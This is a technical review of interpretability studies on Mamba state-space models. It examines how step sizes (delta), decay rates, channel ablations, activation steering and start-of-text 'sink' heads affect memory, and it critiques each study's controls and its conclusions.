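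The model evidently needs layer 17's state for this task, but the experiment doesn't show that it needs the layer's step sizes to vary with the input. Zeroing the write weight removes everything the layer would have stored, including the contributions of B and x. Setting either B or delta to zero everywhere would have had the same effect. Holding each channel's step size at its average would directly test whether the variation matters.

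The damage also doesn't follow the unusual pattern of step sizes, since removing layer 0's state does as much harm as removing layer 17's, even though layer 0 isn't one of the two layers that depart from the sentence-by-sentence pattern. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the critical layers may be essential for processing any text. Testing the same knockouts on short inputs, with the number only a few words back, would help separate the two explanations. *DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2024) also identified layers 16 and 17 as the layers of Mamba-130M that draw on the most distant tokens, which is further evidence of their long reach.

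### Decay rates in layers 16 and 17

The decay rates give some further support. Yamamoto and colleagues examined exp(A), the fraction of a state entry that remains after a step of size 1. These values cluster near 0 over the whole model, but layers 16 and 17 have a larger share near 0.5, so more of their entries fade slowly.

The cluster near 0 may come from initialization rather than training. A channel's 16 entries usually start with rates from -1 to -16, so 14 of them begin with exp(A) below 0.05. The largest starting value of exp(A) is 0.37, so values near 0.5 suggest that training slowed the decay of some entries.

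How much of a passkey survives depends on the sum of the step sizes as well as the decay rate. With exp(A) at 0.5 and steps of 0.01, only 1.6% of the original content remains after 600 tokens. With steps of 0.001, 66% remains. Preserving the passkey therefore requires small steps as well as slow decay, at least in the channels that hold it.

### Does a large step mean uncertainty?

Yamamoto and colleagues also argue that delta corresponds to uncertainty about the state. Their argument adds random noise to the continuous-time equation behind Mamba:

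    dh/dt = A h + B x + noise

Let Q be the strength of the noise, meaning the variance it would add per unit of time if nothing faded. Noise that arrives a time s before the end of the step has shrunk by a factor of exp(A s) when the step ends. Variance shrinks by the square of that factor, exp(2 A s). Adding up the noise from the whole step gives

    added variance = Q * integral of exp(2 A s) for s from 0 to delta
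                   = Q (exp(2 A delta) - 1) / (2A)
                   = Q (1 - exp(2 A delta)) / (2|A|)

The last line uses the fact that A is negative. The noise has a normal distribution, so its entropy (a measure of how spread out the possible states are) rises with the logarithm of this variance. If the previous state is known exactly, a larger delta therefore means more uncertainty about the new state.

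The relationship levels off, as these values for Q = 1 illustrate:

| Step size | Added variance, A = -1 | Added variance, A = -16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.031 |

For small steps, the variance grows almost in proportion to delta. Its upper limit is Q/(2|A|), because after a long enough step the early noise fades as fast as new noise arrives. For an entry with A = -16, the variance reaches 96% of its limit when delta is 0.1, so increasing delta further adds little uncertainty to that entry.

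The condition that the previous state is known exactly is also important. In a noisy system the old state would carry noise from earlier tokens, and a large step would erase some of it. If V is the total variance, then

    V_t = exp(2 A delta) V_(t-1) + Q (1 - exp(2 A delta)) / (2|A|)

When V_(t-1) has reached Q/(2|A|), V_t is the same for any delta, because the new noise exactly replaces the old noise that the step removed. So after a long text, a large step needn't make the state more uncertain than a small one.

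The actual model has no such noise, so the same text always produces the same state, apart from rounding. Yamamoto and colleagues say their result does not follow from the original deterministic model. The result comes from treating delta as time and assuming that noise builds up over time, so it isn't evidence about what the trained model uses delta for.

Yamamoto and colleagues also distinguish this uncertainty from uncertainty about the next word, though they note that steps are large at sentence starts, where the preceding words give little help in predicting what comes next. The gate interpretation explains these large steps more simply, since the layer can erase much of the detail of the previous sentence once it is no longer needed.

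### What the average over channels hides

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the small model has 1,536 channels in each layer and the large one has 5,120. An average over so many channels can barely change even when individual channels change drastically. Judging from the coefficients and fit of the regression for layer 17, that layer's average delta varies by only about 0.001 from word to word. If delta rose by 0.001 in all 1,536 channels, the state would hardly change. The average would also rise by about 0.001 if delta went from nearly 0 to 1.5 in one channel and stayed the same in the rest, but a state entry with A = -1 in that channel would lose 78% of its content.

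Channels with large steps also dominate the average. A channel whose step rises from 2 to 2.2 moves the average as much as 20 channels whose steps double from 0.01 to 0.02. The increase barely changes what the first channel retains, since it was already erasing most of its state at each token, while the memory of the other 20 channels becomes half as long.

The average step size also doesn't determine the average amount of forgetting. Two channels with A = -1 and step sizes of 0 and 2 keep 100% and 14% of their old content, or 57% on average. If both step sizes were 1, the average step size would be the same, but the channels would keep only 37%.

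Channels in trained models do differ in these ways. Jiang and Zhang examined the values that enter the softplus for each combination of layer and token class, using several classes of token. In each of four Mamba models, at least 87% of these combinations had a distribution with two peaks by at least three of four statistical criteria, so an average may describe few of the channels well. They also found channels that respond specifically to the start of a text. In Mamba-130M, these make up 76% of the channels in layer 0 but only 0.5% in the median layer. *LongMamba* (2025) sorts the channels within a layer into local and global ones by how much their content fades over the training length, and a layer's average delta mixes the two groups.

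Research on older gated networks gives a reason to look at individual channels. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) traced information about whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural to the input and forget gates of particular units in an LSTM language model. A small number of other units carried much of the information about syntactic structure. Averaging over all the network's gates could easily have hidden the role of these units.

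## Ablating channels and layers to find where the gate matters

An average over a whole layer can hide the few channels that retain most of the information from earlier tokens. Three research groups looked for those channels, or for the layers that contain them, and then erased, blocked or amplified what they found. Only one group reports changing delta itself, by removing its bias in a single layer, so the interpretation of each result depends on what the experiment altered.

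### Recalling items from a list

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025), Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues tested Mamba's memory with lists, as psychologists do with people. Each input listed short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", then repeated the beginning of one of them, and the model had to supply the missing name. The lists had 8 to 128 statements, and no name appeared twice in a list. The researchers used 50 lists for each position they tested. They worked mainly with Falcon Mamba 7B, a Mamba-1 model with seven billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on a Mamba model with 1.4 billion.

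Statements at both ends of the list did better than those in the middle. Psychologists call the advantage of the first items primacy and that of the last items recency. The survival formula predicts recency, because fewer tokens come after the last statements to erase them. Primacy is harder to explain, because the first statement has the most tokens after it and should be the weakest unless some channels forget almost nothing.

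#### Finding and erasing the long-memory channels

To find such channels, Airlangga and colleagues multiplied the retention factors of all tokens after the first. By the survival formula, this product is the fraction of the first token's write that remains at the end of the list. They counted a channel as long-term memory if the fraction was at least 0.7 in more than 70% of its state entries.

This is a strict test. For 70% to survive, the step sizes multiplied by the magnitude of A can add up to at most 0.36. In a channel with 16 entries at their initial decay rates, at least 12 entries must pass, including one with A = -12, so the step sizes can add up to at most 0.03. A list of eight statements has about 32 tokens if each ends in a full stop. The average step would have to be just under 0.001, the bottom of the range that Gu and Dao's starting biases produce.

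A channel can pass because its steps are small, its decay rates are slow, or both. It can also pass without selecting anything, since a channel with a very low bias would pass even if it took the same tiny step at every token.

The channels that passed were clustered in a few layers of Falcon Mamba, especially layer 17. Layer 17 also stood out in Yamamoto and colleagues' work, but their model was much smaller, so the match is probably a coincidence. Airlangga and colleagues took the three layers with the most long-memory channels and set those channels' retention factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, but it hardly changed when they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

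The smaller model gave a similar result, though the effect was largest with looser thresholds of 0.5. The drop was smaller for lists of 32 statements, probably because that model already had trouble recalling the first statement in a list that long.

Unlike patching delta, this intervention changes forgetting but not the write weight. The update equation implies that a retention factor of zero at a token clears what the channel held before that token but still lets the token's own write in. This differs from Airlangga and colleagues' description of the intervention as blocking early information from entering the channels. If they zeroed the factor at every token of "Mike likes Sara", only the write for "Sara" would remain. The model may therefore have lost the cue that leads to the answer rather than the answer itself.

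The random channels are also a weak control. Suppose a typical channel keeps 1% of its early content until the end of the list. Erasing that content early can remove only this 1% from the final state, so the model's output would hardly change, even if the channel was important for other purposes. The erasure also doesn't affect the later statements, because it happens before the model processes them.

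The ablation supports the claim that information in slowly forgetting channels helps the model recall the first statement. It does not show whether the step size, delta, has to vary from token to token in those channels. Holding each channel's delta at its own small average would test this. If the model still recalled the statement, the low average would be enough.

Airlangga and colleagues also changed layer 31's initial state, replacing the usual zeros with random numbers between 0 and 1. Recall improved, mainly for items in the middle of the list. A Mamba layer doesn't use its own state to compute delta, so the step sizes in layer 31 stayed the same. Something other than that layer's step sizes must therefore cause part of the middle items' disadvantage.

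#### Distractors and recent items

To study recency, Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question. Accuracy fell at every position, and most for the recent statements. They attribute the drop to exponential decay, since the extra tokens give the state more time to fade.

If the inserted tokens have step sizes that add up to S, they multiply everything already in a state entry by exp(A S), whether it arrived early or late. Decay alone therefore can't explain why recent statements lost more than early ones. That can happen only if the model keeps the two in different entries. With S = 2, an entry with A = -0.01 keeps 98% of its content and an entry with A = -1 keeps 14%. Recent statements would lose more if the model read them mostly from fast-decaying entries and read the first statements from slow ones.

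That would fit with the long-memory channels, but nobody ablated the fast channels to check. The random tokens also write to the state and may interfere with the list that way. Das and Zhu, in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*, likewise trace recency to forgetting, and argue that models learn retention factors in too narrow a range. To remedy this, they fix one dimension as permanent memory and another as purely short-term memory.

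#### Repeated verbs

Recall from the middle of a list was worse when every statement used the same verb than when the verbs varied. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to delta, but the measurements they report come from different inputs, 64-token sequences in which a token repeated every 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 positions. They averaged delta over all layers and channels. This average was smallest when the token repeated every 2 positions, and it rose as the repetitions grew further apart.

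Steps were therefore smaller in more repetitive sequences, which means slower forgetting. Yet according to the paper's abstract, repetition shifts delta in a way that makes the model forget middle items. Smaller steps could still hurt recall by making the model write each token more weakly. Consistent with this, early tokens contributed less to the final state in the repetitive sequences. But weaker writing would affect the whole list, and these measurements don't explain why recall would drop most for middle items.

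Recall could also differ for a simpler reason, even if delta were constant. The verb in the question helps to identify the right statement when the verbs vary, but when they are all the same, the model can use only the name. The account of repetition is much weaker than the account of primacy because it rests on a correlation in artificial sequences rather than on an ablation.

### Channels that carry facts between tokens

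*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) used sentences closer to ordinary text, such as "Beats Music is owned by". The model has to name the owner next, so information about Beats Music has to reach the last word from several tokens back. The study used 672 facts that all the models in its main comparison completed correctly.

Endy and colleagues write the state's output as a sum over earlier tokens. The coefficient that connects token j to a later token i combines how strongly the layer writes token j, how much of that write survives, and how token i reads it out. Setting the coefficient to zero blocks only this connection, so token j still erases older content and reaches every other later token. They usually blocked a connection in nine consecutive layers at once, then measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

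In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the Transformers that Endy and colleagues tested, blocking the path from the subject to the last token did the most consistent damage in the later-middle layers, around 70% of the way through the model. In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, a strange result that they leave unexplained.

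#### Slow and fast decay rates

Endy and colleagues then blocked the connection in only some of the channels, which they call features. For each channel, they summed exp(A) over its state entries. They called the third of channels with the largest sums context-dependent and the third with the smallest context-independent.

Blocking the path from the subject in the slow, context-dependent channels did about as much harm as blocking it in all channels, while blocking it in the fast channels had little or no effect. This difference appeared in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models of several sizes. For connections from the relation words, the first token or the last token, however, blocking the slow channels had a similar effect to blocking the fast ones.

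This grouping uses only the decay rates, not Delta. Forgetting depends on both, so the grouping can put channels in the wrong order. A channel with A = -0.1 and a typical Delta of 1 keeps 90% of its content at each token, while a channel with A = -1 and a typical Delta of 0.01 keeps 99%. Endy and colleagues' measure ranks the first channel as slower to forget.

In Mamba-1, the total also depends mostly on a channel's slowest-decaying entries. At the initial decay rates, the entry with A = -1 contributes 63% of the total. In Mamba-2, all the channels in a head have the same decay rate, so the grouping effectively sorts whole heads.

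This measure works well even though it is rough, suggesting that the decay rates, which are the same for every token, account for much of the difference between channels. But slow channels may also tend to take small steps. Sorting the channels by both decay rate and measured step size, then comparing channels that share one and differ in the other, could separate the two effects. Endy and colleagues call this part of their analysis correlational. Blocking the connections tests their causal role, but it can't establish that slow decay makes those channels important.

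Setting the coefficients between distant tokens to zero in the fast channels has little effect, partly because these coefficients are usually close to zero already. The random channels in the list experiment also had a weak effect, partly for a similar reason.

Endy and colleagues suggest that the fast channels enrich individual tokens instead of passing information between them. This is plausible because a channel that forgets quickly can still transform the current token. But they tested it only indirectly, since blocking the path from the subject to the last token leaves the processing of the subject intact. Deleting the fast channels' output at the subject's position would test it directly.

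The width of the window limits how precisely the method can locate an effect, and a nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the layers in the smallest Mamba model. When Endy and colleagues used narrower windows, the effects shrank, but the path from the subject still mattered most at about the same depth.

### The reported bottleneck in layer 20

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues report in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) that layer 20 of Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers numbered from 0, restricts the flow of information through the model. They attribute this largely to the bias of the delta projection, the b in the formula for the step size.

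They used stochastic parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into components of which only a few are active at a time. These are their figures for layer 20 and its neighbors:

| Measure | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Effective rank | 6.25 | 7.59 | 6.49 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.811 | 0.072 | 0.790 |
| KL divergence after ablation | 1.0 | 813.0 | 1.0 |

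Entropy measures how widely a layer spreads information across its components, and effective rank measures how widely it spreads information across dimensions. Gradient sensitivity measures how strongly the training loss responds to a small change. KL divergence measures how far an ablation shifts the model's output probabilities.

The first two measures fit poorly with the word "bottleneck". Layer 20 has the highest entropy and rank of the three, which would normally mean it spreads information more widely than its neighbors. Mohan and colleagues equate high entropy with diverse information flow and low entropy with a bottleneck in their own conference slides.

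The divergence of 813 is striking, but its scale is unclear. If it were an average in nats, ablation would make the model's original predictions about e^813 times less probable, which is hard to believe. The figure may be a sum over many tokens, or Mohan and colleagues may have rescaled it.

#### Which activations the steering multiplies

Mohan and colleagues then tried to relieve the bottleneck by multiplying activations in layer 20 while the model was running, without retraining it. They call this steering.

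For each text, they added up the layer's hidden vectors for all the tokens, giving more weight to tokens with more influence on the rest of the text. They then selected the coordinates that varied a lot between texts, 668 out of 768, and called them "delta-sensitive subspaces". Despite the name, they didn't measure how each coordinate responds to delta. Delta affects the selection only indirectly, through the token weights.

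Next they set each of the 668 coordinates to zero in turn and measured how well the model predicted the next token:

| Effect of zeroing the coordinate | Number of coordinates | Steering factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by more than 2% | 435 | 5 |
| Accuracy changes by 2% or less | 155 | 2 |
| Accuracy rises by more than 2% | 78 | None |

The steering multiplies 590 of the 768 numbers in an activation vector in layer 20. It most likely scales the block's output, after the layer has updated its state and read from it, because each block of this model receives and returns 768 numbers. One diagram in the paper marks the delta projection as the steered component, but that projection produces 1,536 numbers, one for each channel in the layer. The state is larger still, with 16 numbers per channel, or 24,576 in total.

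The difference is important because the possible targets would have very different effects. Take a channel with a bias of -4.6 and a decay rate of -1, and a token that leaves the step size at its usual value:

| Quantity multiplied by 5 | Step size | Old state kept | Effect on writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 99% | None |
| Delta | 0.05 | 95% | Five times as strong |
| Bias | 0.0000000001 | Practically 100% | Almost nothing enters the state |
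| Block output | 0.01 | 99% | None |

Multiplying delta would shorten the channel's memory, and multiplying a negative bias would freeze it. Multiplying the output doesn't change this layer's memory but passes larger values to the layers above, so even a large benefit from steering would be weak evidence about delta.

#### The gains and the controls

Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across five models and six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover question answering, reasoning over several facts, following instructions and long contexts. They chose the steering factors on The Pile, a large text dataset, and did not adjust them for each benchmark. In their slides, they report an improvement of about 23% when they leave out cases where accuracy was already near its maximum or minimum.

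Hyena, one of the models they steered, uses long convolutions and has no step size. Whatever steering does there, it can't work through delta.

The search for the best factor also raises doubts about how reliable the gains are. Without steering, the model predicted the next token correctly 47.0% of the time. Accuracy was 43.0% with a factor of 1.5, 47.4% with a factor of 2, 46.0% with a factor of 3, and 48.5%, the best result, with a factor of 5. A real effect would be unlikely to go down, up, down and up again over such a small range. The measurements may well vary by several points by chance, in which case a gain of 1.5 points means little.

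Mohan and colleagues also compared targets on IFEval, a test of instruction following on which Mamba scored 72.5% without steering:

| Target of the steering | Accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|
| Layer 18 | 65.0% |
| Layer 19 | 69.0% |
| Layer 20, chosen coordinates | 72.5% |
| Layer 21 | 59.0% |
| Layer 22 | 61.0% |
| Layer 20, random coordinates | 67.0% |

Steering the chosen coordinates did not change accuracy, and every other choice lowered it. Layer 20 seems to tolerate amplification better than neighboring layers, but amplifying it did not improve accuracy in this comparison. This result is hard to reconcile with the 17.5% improvement that Mohan and colleagues report for Mamba on the same benchmark.

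Removing activations gave even odder results. On The Pile, where accuracy started at 63.5% this time, removing layer 20's activations raised it to 77.0%. Removing layer 19's activations cut accuracy to 33.0%, and removing layer 21's cut it to 32.0%. Removing the delta-sensitive coordinates in layer 20 as a group raised accuracy to 78.0%, although removing most of them individually had made the model worse.

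So both amplifying and deleting these coordinates seem to help. Mohan and colleagues argue that layer 20 concentrates information too heavily in a few places, and that either change relieves the problem. But this explanation would fit almost any result. Training also directly optimizes next-token prediction, so it should have weakened a layer that was lowering the model's score by 13.5 percentage points. Other researchers would need to reproduce this result before anyone could rely on it.

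#### The bias, the token-dependent part or the layer

Mohan and colleagues report the same sensitivity (0.072) and divergence (813) for layer 20 and for its delta bias alone. They also report that ablating the bias changes 45% of the model's predictions. If the sensitivity and divergence figures describe the whole layer, they don't show that the bias matters more than the rest of the layer.

If they do describe the bias, the damage depends on what replaced it. Setting a bias of -4.6 to zero raises the usual step size from 0.01 to 0.69. With A = -1, the state then loses half its content in one token instead of 69. This would damage any layer that needs a long memory, so the result would show that layer 20 needs small steps, not that the bias is a bottleneck. The comparison with layers 19 and 21 would still be informative if Mohan and colleagues removed the bias there in the same way, since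 the divergence in those layers was only 1.0.

They also call the bias a frozen "master gate", because its gradient is about 11 times smaller than the comparable figure for layer 19. A small gradient means small changes to the bias hardly affect the loss. This is normal both for a parameter that training has already brought close to its best value and for one that doesn't matter much.

The most specific evidence that the delta bias matters comes from a separate attribution method, which estimates how much each parameter contributes to the output. At three checkpoints, the delta bias in layer 20 scored 1.7 to 2.1 times as high as the one in layer 19, and the ratio to layer 21 was larger still. The layer 20 bias is therefore more influential than its neighbors, though not by a huge margin.

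None of this shows that the part of delta that varies with the token matters. Mohan and colleagues argue that Mamba can't adapt its time scale to the input, because the bias is the same for every token and fixed after training. They overlook the other term in the formula, W x_t, which changes the step size at every token. To compare the two terms, they could have held W x_t at its average in layer 20 while leaving the bias alone, and then shifted the bias while leaving W x_t alone.

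Most of the evidence concerns the layer as a whole. The slides report a similar bottleneck in five Mamba models, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, always 83% to 90% of the way through the model. This consistency suggests that layers at this depth have a particular function, but any part of the layer could be responsible. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (2024), also found a key bottleneck, in layer 39, for a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Their explanation involves the short convolution, which moves information about each name one position forward, and the state, which stores the names, but it doesn't depend on delta.

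Layer 20 also doesn't seem to be critical for holding information over long distances. In Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment, the same model did not need that layer's state for passkey retrieval.

Mohan and colleagues also built Stable-Mamba, a redesigned model that they trained from scratch to avoid the bottleneck. It scored 82.0% on a long-context question-answering test, compared with 66.7% for the original. But the redesign made seven changes at once, including three parallel states with different rates of forgetting, more gates and a form of attention. Any of them could have caused the improvement, so the result doesn't show that the delta bias limited the original model.

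## Large steps at the start of a text and at line breaks

In Mamba, delta tends to be large at the first token of a text and at line breaks. Researchers studying this pattern held a channel's step size constant while leaving the rest of the channel alone, which none of the ablations of finished models described so far did. Jiang (2026), in *Detection vs. Execution*, called the pattern the state sink and looked for the channels and heads behind it. The revised version of that paper, Jiang and Zhang's *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, compares ablations of delta with ablations of the output and weakens some of the first version's conclusions.

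The name comes from the attention sink in Transformers, which often give the first token far more attention than its content seems to justify. In one model that Jiang cites, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average. A Transformer's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still assign its weight to some tokens. A Mamba layer has no such constraint and can make all of its writes small, so large steps at the first token need a different explanation.

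The update equation suggests that a large step does different things at the two kinds of token. At the first token the state is still empty, so the equation reduces to

    h_1 = delta_1 B_1 x_1

At the start of a text, the state is empty, so a larger delta erases nothing and only makes the write stronger. If every text opens with the same special token, this write is the same for every text, because no earlier token can influence it. In effect, the model has a learned starting state, and delta sets its size. At a newline, a large step also erases what came before. Jiang describes both cases as resets, but at test time only the newline case is one. In training, however, developers often join documents end to end, so the state can still hold the previous document when a start token arrives. A large step there would clear that document out, and the model may have kept the behavior after training.

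### How a channel or head becomes a specialist

Yamamoto and colleagues had found that a layer's average delta rises at sentence starts. Jiang instead classified individual units (channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2) using the number that enters the softplus. For each unit, Jiang averaged this number over all tokens of one class and subtracted its average over reference tokens outside the class. Jiang used 30 documents from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and four classes: start of text, newline, punctuation, and words preceded by a space.

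If the difference exceeds 0.5 for exactly one class, the unit is a specialist for that class. A unit that passes for two classes is a dual unit, and one that passes for three or more is a generalist. These are the shares for start-of-text specialists ("start specialists" from here on) and for dual units, averaged over layers:

| Model | Units per layer | Start specialists | Dual units |
|---|---|---|---|
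| Mamba-1 130M | 1,536 channels | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Mamba-1 370M | 2,048 channels | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Mamba-1 1.4B | 4,096 channels | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5,120 channels | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Mamba-2 130M | 24 heads | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 64 heads | 8.2% | 26.9% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 80 heads | 5.0% | 35.4% |

The share of start specialists grows with model size in Mamba-1 but not in Mamba-2. Their location also changes with size in Mamba-1. In the smallest model, 76.0% of the channels in layer 0 are start specialists. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the share in layer 0 is only 10.0%, while another layer reaches 92.9%.

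A specialist's step at the start token is larger than usual for that channel, but it needn't be large. Jiang chose the threshold of 0.5 because a softplus input of 0.5 gives a step size of 0.97, which would count as an open gate. But the rule applies the threshold to a difference between two averages. A channel therefore qualifies if its input rises from -4.6 to just above -4.1, although its step size only grows from 0.010 to 0.016 and an entry with A = -1 still keeps 98% of its content. A rise from 2.0 to 2.4 is too small to qualify, although it increases the step size from 2.13 to 2.49.

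### Other measures find other units

Jiang compared the start specialists with the units that rank highest on four other measures of sink-like behavior. The first, from work on compressing Mamba models, detects unusually large inputs to the state. The second, from LongMamba, estimates how much of a channel's content survives. The third is the share of tokens at which the softplus input exceeds 0.7, and the fourth is a score computed from the learned decay rate alone.

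The comparison used the top 10% of units on each measure, with overlap defined as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. Jiang had predicted an overlap above 0.4 for at least three of the four measures. The reported range was 0.07 to 0.15, with chance at about 0.05, which means that two sets of equal size share only 13% to 26% of their members.

In Mamba-2, the delta-based measure agreed least with the specialist labels, with an overlap of roughly 0.03 to 0.07. This makes sense because a head with a high bias exceeds 0.7 at nearly every token and scores high on this measure, but it isn't a specialist unless its input rises further at the start token.

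Jiang also expected units with frequent large steps to preserve less of their content. The correlation was about -0.44 in the two larger Mamba-2 models, as predicted, but between -0.02 and +0.20 in Mamba-1. How much content survives depends on the decay rates and the sum of all the steps, rather than on how often a step passes a threshold, so the two measures can be weakly correlated even though both involve delta.

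Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, use another definition of the sink, based on the first token's weight when a layer's output is written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, as Endy and colleagues did. In Falcon Mamba 7B, they sampled 200 channels per layer and counted a channel as a sink if the first token's score passed 0.3. The proportion of sink channels rose with depth, and in the last layers the first token dominated nearly all the others. They call this the first observation of an attention sink in a state-space model, the family that includes Mamba. Jiang's study came out months earlier but measured a different quantity.

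The weight that Nguyen and colleagues measured combines the first token's step size with B, C and how much of the first write survives. The first token could therefore have a large weight because the steps at all later tokens are small, even if its own step is ordinary. Their theoretical explanation doesn't require a large first step either. They treat depth as continuous time and assume, for the main theorem, that all channels share one step-size function and one decay rate. The first token's vector then stays fixed, because no earlier token acts on it, while the vectors of nearly all later tokens converge on its direction or the opposite one. The argument extends to Transformers that read from left to right, which have no step size.

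"Sink" can refer to a large step, a surviving state or a heavy weight in the output, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

### Removing the output and flattening the step size

Jiang and Zhang's main ablations set the output gate of the chosen units to zero. The unit goes on computing delta and updating its state, but nothing leaves it. This tests whether the unit matters, without testing why. Other ablations replaced delta with zero or with its median. The table gives the resulting increase in loss on the first eight tokens after the start of a text, in nats, when the researchers changed the start specialists in every layer:

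| Model | Delta "zeroed" | Delta held at its median | Output removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

In the Mamba-1 row, zeroing delta does three-quarters as much harm as removing the output, apparently because it disables the channel's state. In vLLM's *mamba_ssm*, a module of an open-source program for running language models, a delta of 0 at every token makes every write 0, so the state starts empty and stays empty. Only the bypass around the state still works. The 3.02 nats therefore measure the harm from removing the state of about a fifth of the model's channels, rather than the contribution of delta alone. This is an inference from the equations, but another reading is unlikely.

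Holding delta at its median is a closer test of selectivity. The channel keeps writing and forgetting at a typical rate, and B, C and x still vary, but the channel can no longer take a larger step at one token than at another. This raised the loss by 0.30 nats, which lowers the probability of the right token by about 26%. The effect isn't negligible, though it is only a tenth as large as that of zeroing.

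The 0.30 could overstate or understate how much the variable steps in these channels matter. A start specialist normally takes a larger step at the start token, so fixing the step at its median weakens a write that later layers were trained to use. A model trained with constant steps in these channels might adjust and lose less. On the other hand, the other four-fifths of the channels kept their variable steps and could compensate for the fixed ones. The score also covers only eight tokens, too few to reveal damage to memory over hundreds.

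In Mamba-2, "zeroing" instead means that the researchers set the token-dependent input to zero before the softplus. The Hugging Face code then adds the learned bias b, so the step size becomes softplus(b), a positive constant, and the head continues to write. Both delta conditions in Mamba-2 therefore make the step size constant but not zero, which would explain why they give the same result.

Of the figures 3.02 and 0.03, one comes from switching off a memory and the other from making its pace constant, so the contrast between them isn't a difference between the architectures. The medians, 0.30 and 0.03, are more comparable, but the models still differ about twentyfold in size, and the sets make up 19% of the units in one and 5% in the other.

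Jiang and Zhang selected these Mamba-2 heads because their step sizes rise at the start token. Removing the heads' output does considerable harm on the first eight tokens, but removing the variation in their step sizes does almost none. The heads' contribution to those tokens therefore hardly depends on the step-size variation for which they were selected.

#### Two complications with the output gate

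The first version of the paper also fixed the output gate at a constant instead of zero. In Mamba-1 130M, this raised the loss by 26.62 nats more than it did for randomly chosen channels, about seven times the difference found when the output was removed. Jiang took this as confirmation that the effect works through Mamba's selectivity. But the output gate acts after the layer has updated and read its state, so fixing it does not change delta within that layer. A more likely reason for the large increase is that the gate normally suppresses or reverses these channels' output at many tokens, while a constant gate of 0.73 lets it through at every token.

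In Mamba-2, removing a head's output also affects the other heads. Dao and Gu added a normalization step near the end of the block to keep larger models stable. In Hugging Face's code, this step comes after the output gate and divides the whole layer's values by their overall size. Silencing some heads reduces that size, so the remaining heads' values grow. If the silenced heads made up 5% of the layer's total squared value, the others would grow by 2.6%. If they made up half, the others would grow by 41%. Comparing with random heads corrects for this only if the random heads normally make up a similar share. Some of the 1.73 nats may therefore come from the change to the remaining heads.

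### Results at newlines

The finding that flattening delta does little harm applies to tokens after the start of a text. The interventions rank in a different order on newlines, so the table doesn't establish what delta does at line breaks.

Removing the output of the start specialists in Mamba-2 2.7B raised the loss on WikiText-2 by 7.32 nats on newlines, compared with 1.73 after the start of a text. The large effect on newlines is surprising because, by definition, none of these heads had passed the threshold for newlines. On Pile-10k, a more varied collection that includes code and web pages, the loss rose less on newlines (1.64 nats) than after the start (2.39). Jiang suggests that text starts and newlines are linked in WikiText-2 because its articles begin and break into paragraphs in a regular way, while a newline in The Pile may end a line of code, a list item or a line of a poem.

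*Detection vs. Execution* gives two definitions of the newline score, so it isn't entirely clear what the score measures. The first is the loss on tokens where the next token is a newline, and the second is the loss on the eight tokens after a boundary. A model predicts a newline before processing it, so under the first definition a large step at that newline comes too late to affect the score, and the experiment can't test whether the step usefully clears the state.

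The newline results also depend on the threshold that defines a specialist. In Mamba-2 1.3B on WikiText-2, removing the start specialists increased the loss by 3.11 nats more than removing random heads when the threshold was 0.5, but by 1.70 nats less when it was 0.4. The difference varied less in the larger model, from 5.26 to 8.17 nats for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

#### Do the dual heads detect boundaries?

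Jiang originally argued that in Mamba-2, the dual heads detect boundaries and the start specialists act on them. There are several times as many dual heads as start specialists. Part of the evidence was that the dual heads' softplus inputs form similar patterns at start tokens and newlines. In the largest model, the cosine similarity between these patterns was 0.89 for the dual heads and 0.54 for the start specialists, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

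A reviewer objected that this was circular, since dual heads are defined as heads that pass for two classes. Jiang and Zhang responded with further comparisons. Generalist heads, which had not been selected for any pair of classes, reached 0.91, and random heads matched for number and depth reached 0.86. The similarity is evidently common among Mamba-2 heads, and in the revision Jiang and Zhang treat it as weak evidence for a separate function.

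The ablations don't show clearly separate roles for the heads either. Removing the dual heads of Mamba-2 2.7B lowered the newline loss by 0.87 nats, and removing the start specialists raised it by 7.50. Removing both raised it by 9.36, well above the 6.63 that the two separate effects add up to. The dual heads thus seem to help with newlines only when the start specialists are gone, as a backup would. After the start of a text, removing the dual heads alone raised the loss by 2.75 nats, more than the 2.06 for the start specialists in the same comparison, though there were about seven times as many dual heads.

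### A second set of heads with the same effect

Removing a set of heads can do more damage than removing random heads even if the set is not the mechanism behind a behavior. To check for this, Jiang and Zhang chose a second set, equal in number to the start specialists but selected differently. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 belonged to both. Removing the second set's output did at least as much damage as removing the first set's.

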